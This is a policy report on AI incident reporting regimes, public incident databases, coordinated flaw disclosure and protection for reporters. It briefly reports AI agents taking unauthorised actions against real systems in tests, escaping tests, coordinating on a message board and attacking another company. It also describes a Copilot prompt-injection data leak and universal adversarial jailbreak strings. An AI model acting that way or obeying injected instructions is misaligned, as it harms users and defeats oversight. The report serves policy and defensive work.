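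The EU's Code does not require an incident report for a near miss. The AI Office may hear of one only if the provider concludes that the near miss has seriously weakened the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Under the Korean guidelines, a company can't wait until it has made that assessment before reporting. But the company still judges whether a risk is systemic, so a minor near miss would not need a report.

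| | India's proposed database | South Korea's financial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not limited to one sector | Financial companies |
| Trigger | AI incidents | An AI incident with systemic risk that has occurred or may occur |
| Deadline | None set | "Immediately" |
| Penalty for not reporting | None, by design | None stated |
| Status in July 2026 | Proposed | Issued, but voluntary |

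The Korean guidelines are formally weak because they are voluntary, but a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. Their more serious limitation is that they cover only finance, so they do not apply to a Korean hospital or a model's developer.

In the first section, Wei and Heim counted South Korea among the jurisdictions with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in the country's main AI law. They probably define reporting differently. The law requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for managing safety incidents and to send the government the results, but it does not require them to report each incident. A draft rule for these developers was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may partly close this gap.

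### China

China handles AI incidents partly through general cybersecurity law. Its national rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them, whether the cause is an attack, human error or a software defect. For incidents above a set level of severity, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other operators have four. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU or the US state laws.

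Under the cybersecurity rules, an AI failure that shut down a power company's control system might have to be reported within an hour. The rules would probably not apply if a chatbot gave a user fatal medical advice, because the network and its data would be unharmed.

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the system from generating and spreading it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. Because these duties apply to illegal content and activities, a provider might not have to report an answer that is harmful but lawful. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also drawn up a voluntary guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

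The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares China with 23 other countries, including the United States. It counts a country's arrangements for incident reporting as relatively stable only if the country has an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and published records since 2024 showing that officials received or handled specific cases. About a quarter of the countries met this standard, while about two-thirds passed a separate test on monitoring AI risks. Governments therefore seem better at monitoring risks in general than at collecting reports of individual failures.

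The assessment did not count general cybersecurity rules, so China received no credit for its one-hour and four-hour deadlines. It also required published records. An office that kept all its reports confidential, as California's does, would supply no evidence for this requirement, even if it handled every report well. The assessment, whose writers came from institutions in Beijing, did not include an overall ranking of countries.

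### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. In 2024, Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that this left a gap. Some regulators would collect reports, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would have no central, up-to-date picture of incidents. The department could miss four kinds in particular:

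- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that act against their instructions
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse of AI, for example in disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists

If a British hospital used the triage model, the medical device regulator might hear about its failures. It is less clear who would hear about a general-purpose chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to commit suicide, because nobody sold it as a medical device. The model behind that chatbot might also cause failures in a bank and a school, and no single regulator would see all three failures.

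Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own public services, which it could do without regulating any company. Shaffer Shane also recommended that it ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build its capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

Two years later, the main gap remained. Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding UK provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, all in laws on online safety and crime. None places a duty on a model's provider. The only operative provision on incident reporting is in a voluntary template from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Developers who follow the template set up reporting procedures but need not report anything.

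In July 2026, the institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people. It had recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. The institute published this voluntarily, since none of the British rules in the survey required it to, and a company in the same position could have withheld the information.

### The OECD's common format

If every country designs its own form, the reports will be hard to combine. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a format that any country could use. They collected 88 possible fields from four sources: an OECD system for classifying AI, the OECD's database of product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled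 gaps.

Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was related to it, for example as a direct cause, as a contributing factor or through human error
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm, such as physical, economic or a breach of human rights

The other 22 are optional. They include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or used it. A reporter can also give the number of people affected, the system's level of autonomy, any link to its training data, what anyone has done about the problem, and how to reproduce it.

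Because "hazard" is one of the severity levels, people can use the form to report a danger before anyone is hurt, even in a country whose law requires reports only of actual harm. Anyone may fill in the form, so it makes sense to keep the list of mandatory fields short. A patient who receives a late diagnosis may not know which model ranked the emergency department's patients, and could not submit the form if a version number were required.

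A company knows, or can find out, which version of a system it was running and when the failure began, so it has no good reason to omit these details from a report. Without them, nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same model. Perset and colleagues expect that some countries will make more fields mandatory. The system's name, version and the date would be the obvious ones to require from companies.

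The format also lacks some things that regulators need. It leaves deadlines to national law. It has no field for the date the company discovered the incident, and no common reference number to link reports on the same event.

### One incident, three reports

Suppose a European developer has signed the Code of Practice and offers a general-purpose model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An Indian company hosts the model on its servers, which also serve customers in Europe. A Brazilian court uses the model to summarise case files.

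On Monday at 9 a.m., the Indian company notices that an attacker has used an AI tool to break into its servers, and tells the developer. The developer later learns from its logs that the attacker changed the model's hidden instructions on the previous Friday. Since that Friday, the model has been leaving out evidence that helps defendants. The Brazilian court discovers an omission on Thursday at 10 a.m., in a summary from Tuesday.

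Each organisation must report to a different authority. The table shows how each might truthfully fill in the OECD's fields. The Brazilian deadline in the table is assumed to run from discovery.

| | Indian hosting company | Brazilian court | European developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CERT-In | Judicial authorities | EU AI Office |
| Deadline | 6 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Report due | Monday, 3 p.m. | Sunday, 10 a.m. | Saturday |
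| Date of first known occurrence | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
| Relation to AI | Intentional misuse, by the attacker | Direct cause of the faulty summary | Contributing factor |
| Severity | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic | Human rights | Human rights and economic |
| System | The server software | The court's summary tool | The model and its version |

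The Indian company has the first deadline, although it knows the least about the harm. On Monday afternoon it can report a break-in, but it knows nothing about the defendants, and the court that knows about the missing evidence can't see the servers. Only the developer can connect the break-in to the missing evidence, and its report goes to an office in Brussels that has no duty to pass it to India or Brazil.

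A common format would help only a little. The three reports give different dates, causes and systems, so an analyst could easily take them for three separate incidents. If each organisation filled in only the mandatory fields, the reports might not contain a date, a country or the model's name.

Schwab and colleagues found that under every duty they surveyed, a single organisation reports on what it controls, and no body is responsible for combining the reports. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, fewer than 30% of countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information on AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises.

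A shared reference number would be a useful improvement and easy to add. The Indian company could create one with its first report and give it to the developer, which would pass it on to every affected customer. The three authorities could then match their reports even if the organisations described the event differently, as long as their laws allowed them to share the reports.

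## Public incident databases and the disclosure of flaws

Outside road traffic and medical devices, governments publish few reports of AI incidents. The public record comes mainly from two databases that rely on published sources: the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and an automated news monitor run by the OECD. Neither organization can require anyone to supply information, and both usually learn of a problem only once it is public. Reporting a flaw before it hurts anyone requires a different channel, which cybersecurity has had for decades.

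### How the AI Incident Database makes an entry

Sean McGregor began work on the database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, as McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. Editors then apply the rules set out by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They admit an event if it meets five conditions:

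- It is a specific event, not a general risk or trend.
- An AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which one.
- The system helped to cause the harm.
- The harm or near harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

Editors judge the third condition by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company leaves its AI project's files unprotected and employees' data leak, the event does not meet the condition. A legal brief with AI-invented citations meets it only once a lawyer files the brief in court.

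Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. In the hospital triage example, the nurse who noticed the sick woman on the first night was outside the system, so the database could record that night as an incident. If the software had detected the missing breathing rate and withheld its score, the event would usually not have qualified, because a built-in safeguard had worked. Editors file a risk that has not yet led to an event as an "issue" instead.

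The database stores each source as a report and creates a numbered incident for each event. Editors attach every report about the event to that incident, including later articles, lawsuits and recalls. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way again, they may record it as a "variant" of the first incident. This partly solves the counting problem from the first section, where one update harmed eleven patients. The database would probably record one incident and ten variants, if someone had published each case. But editors can also create separate incidents when merging would hide important differences, so the count depends partly on their judgement.

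An editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor dates the incident by when it happened, not when the news story appeared, and tags the developer, the deployer, the system and those harmed. Many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the database records public claims without investigating them.

### How the OECD's monitor makes an entry

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor, uses software to find and classify incidents and hazards in the news, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes no human editor at any step. The news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's software takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. Language models then label each event as an incident,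 a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles get different labels, the event gets the most common one.

A language model then uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the country, type of harm and severity. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

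The software collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a long-running story can produce several entries. On 4 December 2026, for example, the monitor listed the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests months earlier. The AI Incident Database would treat such news as a response to the original incidents.

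| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public documents that anyone may submit | News articles |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Risks without an event | Separate category of issues | Hazards, included in the total |
| Later news of the same event | Joins the existing entry | May become a new entry |
| Size in late 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November) | About 19,660 entries (5 December) |

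The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards. On 5 December, 11 of the monitor's 17 newest entries were hazards. They included Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 and a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned about AI. Two entries appeared to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

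Some labels don't fit the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. In one of the 17 entries, a scammer deceived an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated photos. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money, but the monitor labelled the event an incident. Seventeen entries from two days are too few to estimate an error rate, but mislabelled entries like this one are a reason for researchers to read entries before counting them.

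### How well software can sort the reports

Editors of the AI Incident Database match new reports to incidents by hand, which takes longer as the collection grows. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help, using an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranked the incidents by how closely their numbers matched the report's.

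The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the reports and tested them on 475 others. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77.2%. A traditional word-matching method scored 58.4%.

These are good results for a tool that suggests matches to an editor. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. Deciding whether a report describes a new incident is harder, and it determines whether the incident count goes up. For example, two fake videos of the same politician can have almost identical descriptions and still be separate incidents. Russo and colleagues did not try the software in the editors' daily work.

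Researchers also use language models to classify incidents after editors have published them. In an earlier system from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, two people independently classified every incident and others reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. The tracker now rates 13 types of harm on a five-level scale. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page says that the software agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page doesn't report how often the experts agree, so readers can't tell how reliable the software's ratings are from this comparison.

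### Why more entries need not mean more harm

The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents in sequence, so readers can tell from the numbers how quickly editors add them. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Figures for later months come from Atherton's subsequent roundups and the newest number on the database's front page in mid-November 2026.

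| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 |

The rate rose from about one incident a day to about two. Some of this growth reflects what editors chose to look for. In the May to July batch, at least 15 of the 148 incidents concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local coverage. The same batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

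The OECD reported about 17,048 entries in its monitor in mid-September. By 5 December there were about 19,660, an increase of roughly 33 a day. Some of the added entries may be older events, since the OECD has been reprocessing its archive. The OECD also notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. The count can rise while the share falls. If journalists cover 1,000 AI events a day and 3% are incidents or hazards, the daily count is 30. If they later cover 2,000 a day and the share is 2.5%, the count is 50. Neither the count nor the share measures the rate of harm, which would require dividing by how much people use AI.

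Harm can also grow without appearing in either database. Atherton and McGregor expect events in wealthy countries, at famous companies and in English-language news to be overrepresented, and events inside private organisations to be underrepresented. In September 2026, Marcus, citing Axios, reported at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other developers (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Most were not known to have caused harm, so they would probably not qualify for the AI Incident Database, but outsiders can't check which ones would.

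Public incident databases are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened, and how, but they can't show how common it is. For example, a hospital that plans to buy a triage model can search them for past failures of similar models.

### Why companies and governments hold back

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share records of incidents. In June 2026, McGregor concluded that this had not happened as intended, mainly because of how people define an incident. If an incident is an event that harmed someone, a company that records one in detail may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A government that publishes such records increases the legal risk to powerful companies, which will resist. Governments can collect data on security flaws much more easily because most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public.

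McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them as such, and widen the scope later. McGregor also sees promise in H.R. 9333, a federal bill introduced in June 2026 that would define competing terms and prepare for federal incident reporting.

The advice to companies is realistic, but following it would sacrifice much of the database's purpose. If every company turns its incidents into private requirements, its competitors can still make the same mistakes. Starting with security would also leave out most of what the database records, so McGregor's plan works only if governments then widen the scope. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July, only 11 were in the group that covers agents and cybersecurity. Scams and impersonation accounted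 for 27, influence operations for 25, and errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records for 19.

### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET proposes a system with three channels, because each one misses events that the others could catch. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Other people and groups could report voluntarily under published guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own easily accessible channel.

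In the triage example, the supplier would have to report the case of the man who ended up in intensive care. The law might not cover the near miss on the first night, but the nurse could report it voluntarily. If neither the hospital nor the supplier reported the man's case, his family still could.

CSET bases the proposal on experience in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. CSET therefore wants one national framework with minimum requirements, which individual agencies could adapt to their sectors. In a follow-up paper, CSET lists what a mandatory report should contain:

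- the type of incident
- the nature and severity of the harm
- technical data
- the people and organisations affected
- the context and circumstances

Unlike the OECD's common format, CSET's list makes technical data mandatory. That requirement suits reports from companies, but for reports from citizens the list could serve only as a guide.

CSET leaves regulators to decide which incidents companies must report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues suggest starting with narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harm to voluntary reports. They argue that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or flood the system with poor data. But a definition can also be too narrow, as California's is. A narrow duty leaves near misses to voluntary reporting, which few companies may use, as happened with NASA's scheme for railways.

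Three channels would also produce several reports of the same event. The supplier, the nurse and the family would describe it differently, and somebody would have to notice that their reports concerned the same software. A tool like Russo and colleagues' could suggest matches, but only if the agencies put their reports in one place.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Cybersecurity researchers often find flaws before anyone has exploited them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the responsible company privately and delays publication so that the company can fix the flaw. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and documents, went through this process in 2025.

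1. **Private report.** In January, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data by sending a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential information.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The company confirms that it has the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and judges its severity. Microsoft rated this one critical.
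3. **Repair period.** The finder keeps the flaw secret for an agreed time. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days, which gives a company time to act but prevents it from ignoring the report indefinitely. Microsoft took longer than that and repaired Copilot on its own servers in May.
4. **Publication.** The researchers published the details in June, so developers of similar assistants could check their own products.

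The flaw also received the number CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of known software flaws that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation maintains. Authorised organisations, including many software companies, assign the numbers. A hospital's security team can use the number to find the right fix even if the supplier, the finder and the press describe the flaw differently. Incident reports in different countries lack such a shared reference.

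Companies find it easier to accept reporting flaws than reporting incidents, because a flaw can be reported even if it has harmed no one. This is one reason McGregor wants governments to build on security practice.

### Extending disclosure to AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind software security, and proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws and legally protect researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers and other organisations that the flaw might affect.

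The wide scope matters because many flaws in AI involve no attacker. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, a security team may reject the report as outside its responsibilities. Under the proposal, the developer would have a channel for such reports.

The standard form would include the system's version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it occurs. Frequency matters more for these flaws than for most software bugs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 200 attempts, a developer that tries the same question five times has about a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. The finder therefore needs to state how many attempts the test took, and the developer needs to make at least as many.

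### A flaw that no single company can repair

Coordinated disclosure worked for Copilot because one company controlled the product. It is harder when a flaw affects models from several companies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that searches for strings of characters that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers ran the search on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the strings often worked on closed models too. The attack succeeded on 66% of the requests they tried with Google's PaLM 2, compared with only 2.1% with Anthropic's Claude 2.

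The researchers notified the companies behind the closed models before publishing. The companies could then block those particular strings, but the software could generate new ones, and the weakness that made the strings work remained.

Longpre and colleagues' coordination centre would help most with the first step, because the finder could send it one report instead of working out which companies to contact, and each developer could then test its own models. Getting developers to acknowledge the flaw would be harder. A developer whose model failed 66% of the time would surely accept the report, but one whose model failed 2.1% of the time might decide that it was not affected.

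A fixed repair period makes little sense if nobody knows how to fully repair the flaw. The centre could instead set a date by which each developer must state what it has done and how far the attack's success rate has fallen. A single identifier for the technique, with a separate status for each model, would show that the models share the flaw. Without separate statuses, users could see the flaw marked as repaired because one developer had blocked a few strings.

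Cybersecurity has handled flaws shared by many products before. In June 2017, Google researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern processors. The chipmakers and operating system makers prepared updates in secret for seven months. The news came out in January 2018, a few days earlier than planned, and the updates reduced the danger but did not eliminate it.

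That worked fairly well because a small number of companies could update most of the world's computers. Developers of closed AI models can also fix them centrally, because the models run on the developers' servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded. People running those copies need a public warning, which also tells attackers that the flaw exists. Whoever finds the flaw could at first publish the attack technique and its success rates without including working attack strings. A hospital could then reduce the harm from a successful attack, for example by cutting its chatbot's access to patient records.

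The proposal would get warnings to more of the people who need them and make the remaining risk easier to compare. It would not repair the flaw, and warnings about open-weight models might not reach everyone who needs them.

### What the largest developers share privately

The largest developers already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists six participants in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

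The agreement covers flaws that attackers could exploit, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to test their models or improve safeguards. This reduces the risk that a company's warning will help a competitor build a better product.

Such a channel would be useful early in a case like that of Zou and colleagues, because one company could quickly warn the other five without revealing the working strings to attackers. But most organisations that run open-weight models would not receive the warning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public evidence that xAI, another large developer, systematically shares such information with other companies.

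The Forum publicly describes who takes part, what they may share and how they may use it, but outsiders can't verify how well the agreement works. The Forum says that its first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no example and no count of warnings. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. A member could withhold an embarrassing warning without the public knowing.

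Some secrecy is justified, since others can copy a published attack. But the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings in each category, how many led to a change, and how long the changes took. An independent auditor could check these figures against the confidential records.

The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory ones. Companies would probably share less if every exchange could start a regulatory case. But a voluntary channel lets the company with the problem decide whether to disclose it. When OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, the agreement would have allowed OpenAI to warn the other participants but not required it to. Hugging Face was not one of the six companies in the pilot.

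## Protecting those who report

Under a voluntary agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's, a company with an embarrassing problem decides whether to tell anyone. A legal duty to report should remove that choice, but a company can still ignore the duty if it expects nobody to find out. Lawmakers can respond by punishing concealment, treating companies that come forward more leniently, or protecting the employees and outside researchers who might reveal the problem.

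### When silence is cheaper

A simple model shows how strong the temptation can be. Let L be the cost to a company once an incident is known, including penalties, compensation, repairs and lost customers. Let q be the chance that the incident becomes known without a report, F the extra penalty for concealing it, and d the discount for reporting it. A company that reports pays L − d. A company that stays silent pays L + F with probability q and otherwise pays nothing. If it weighs only these costs, it reports when

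L − d < q(L + F)

Suppose L is $10 million, q is 0.2 and F is $1 million, the maximum penalty per violation in California. Silence then costs 0.2 × $11 million, or $2.2 million on average, while reporting without a discount costs $10 million. Reporting becomes cheaper if F exceeds $40 million or the discount d exceeds $7.8 million. The table shows how these thresholds fall as discovery becomes more likely.

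| Chance of discovery without a report | Concealment penalty needed if there is no discount | Discount needed if the concealment penalty is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $40 million | $7.8 million |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| 0.8 | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the necessary penalty by three quarters. The EU can already fine a company more than $40 million if its turnover is above about $1.3 billion, since fines can reach 3% of turnover. But a company will plan for the fine it expects, which may be far below the maximum.

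Near misses are the hardest incidents to get companies to report. If an agent almost escapes from a test and only two engineers notice, q is close to zero, and so is the expected loss from staying silent. A company will then volunteer the near miss only if the discount covers almost all of L, so that it loses almost nothing by reporting.

This model treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can also file an incomplete report. Cruise reported its 2023 crash on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The model also assumes that the company already knows about the incident, but if the penalty for hiding problems is severe, a company may prefer not to look for them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

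A flaw that is kept secret may go unrepaired, and if it later causes a second incident, the first will probably come out too. Other developers could avoid the same failure if they heard about it, but this benefit doesn't appear in the company's accounts. People within the company may also disagree about whether to report. An engineer may risk their career by reporting a failure that a manager wants to keep quiet, perhaps to hide a mistake from the board.

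### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency decided the programme would work much better if NASA received and analysed the reports, because people would be more willing to write to an agency that doesn't police them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) under an agreement with the FAA since August 1975. A report goes through these steps:

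1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of an actual or potential safety problem. The reporter's identity is on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.
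3. For all other reports, analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the date on the strip and returns it without keeping a copy.
4. Staff delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the account.
5. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them, and publishes periodic findings from the reports.

The analysts are active or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. NASA says they are not allowed to have an ongoing employment relationship with the FAA or an airline. The FAA has promised not to ask for information that would identify anyone in a report, and a federal regulation forbids it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

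The FAA may still learn about a violation in another way, for example from radar. The returned strip then becomes valuable, because it proves that the pilot reported the event. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
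- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver is much narrower than immunity. A finding of violation stays on the record and counts against the pilot for five years, so the waiver in effect works once in that period, although pilots can file as many reports as they like. The first condition, that the violation be "inadvertent and not deliberate", can also cause trouble. AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, written by a lawyer who advises members of the pilots' association, urges pilots to file reports but singles out this requirement. A pilot who misreads an altitude should qualify, but not one who knowingly skips an inspection. Safety specialists call an approach that separates honest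 error from recklessness a just culture.

### Whether the aviation system made flying safer

NASA has received more than 2 million reports, which shows that people in aviation trust the system. The FAA uses the reports to correct defects, and the 1974 crash is a clear example of an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. But researchers can't tell from the number of reports how many accidents the system has prevented, because a rise may only mean that people are reporting more of their mistakes. They also have no similar group of pilots without the system to compare, because it started for all of American aviation at once. Comparing accidents before and after it started wouldn't isolate its effect, because in the following decades airlines also adopted better simulators, more reliable engines, and devices that warn of nearby aircraft and rising ground.

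It is also hard to say which protection matters most. In the law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun asks whether "immunity" is the vital provision. Pilots who file a report get a neutral recipient, the removal of names and the possible waiver together, so participation figures alone can't separate their effects. NASA's similar scheme for railways showed that the combination doesn't guarantee success. ASRS is therefore good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they are strongly protected, but weaker evidence that their reports make the industry safer.

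Parts of the system would be hard to copy for AI. The waiver protects a pilot's personal licence, but AI engineers don't have one, and they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. Removing names would also protect them less. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have pilot certificates, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that several hundred agents had attacked another company would identify the developer to most people in the industry, no matter what NASA's analysts deleted.

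A neutral recipient is easier to find. NIST can't fine anyone, which makes it the closest American equivalent to NASA. The federal guidance of October 2026 already lists it as one place to send reports. The state offices in California and New York are less suitable, because both can pass reports to an attorney general who can sue.

An AI incident reporting system based on this model would also need aviation's exclusions. ASRS is for hazards, near misses and minor violations. A similar system for AI would have been well suited to reports about the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026, but not to reports about the July attack on Hugging Face, which harmed another company.

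### Why hospitals record so little of the harm they cause

American hospitals have had internal reporting systems for decades, but these systems still miss much of the harm patients suffer. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, estimated that they captured only 14% of harm events among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

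Reviewers at the HHS Office of Inspector General found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. In a later study, the office asked hospitals what had become of 266 of these events, and 154 hospitals replied. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% of the events did not appear in any reporting or surveillance system, and that the answers were unclear for another 16%. Hospitals reported few of the remaining events to the authorities, according to the office's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

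| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| The watchdog asked hospitals about the event | 266 |
| The hospital had captured it | 94 |
| Federal or state rules required an external report | 15 |
| The hospital made that report | 5 |

The rise from 14% to about 35% isn't necessarily an improvement, because the later study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. The last two numbers in the table are too small to give a precise compliance rate. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found a similar problem in nursing homes, which failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries, according to its *Adverse Events* page.

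The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the missed events largely to narrow definitions of harm. Many hospitals explained that staff had not considered the event to be harm, or that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to safer care. A hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that its nurses were afraid to speak up, so the survey may understate fear as a cause. But narrow definitions would suppress reports even where nobody was afraid.

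These hospitals already had access to a strong legal protection, which had existed for 13 years when the patients in the study left hospital. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that studies errors and suggests improvements. People who sue the hospital generally can't obtain this material. Such protection can make people willing to report what they recognise as an incident, but it doesn't lead them to report events they don't recognise as incidents.

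### Whistleblowers in AI companies

Employees can also bypass their employer by whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, often against its wishes. This raises q even when the company has chosen not to disclose the problem.

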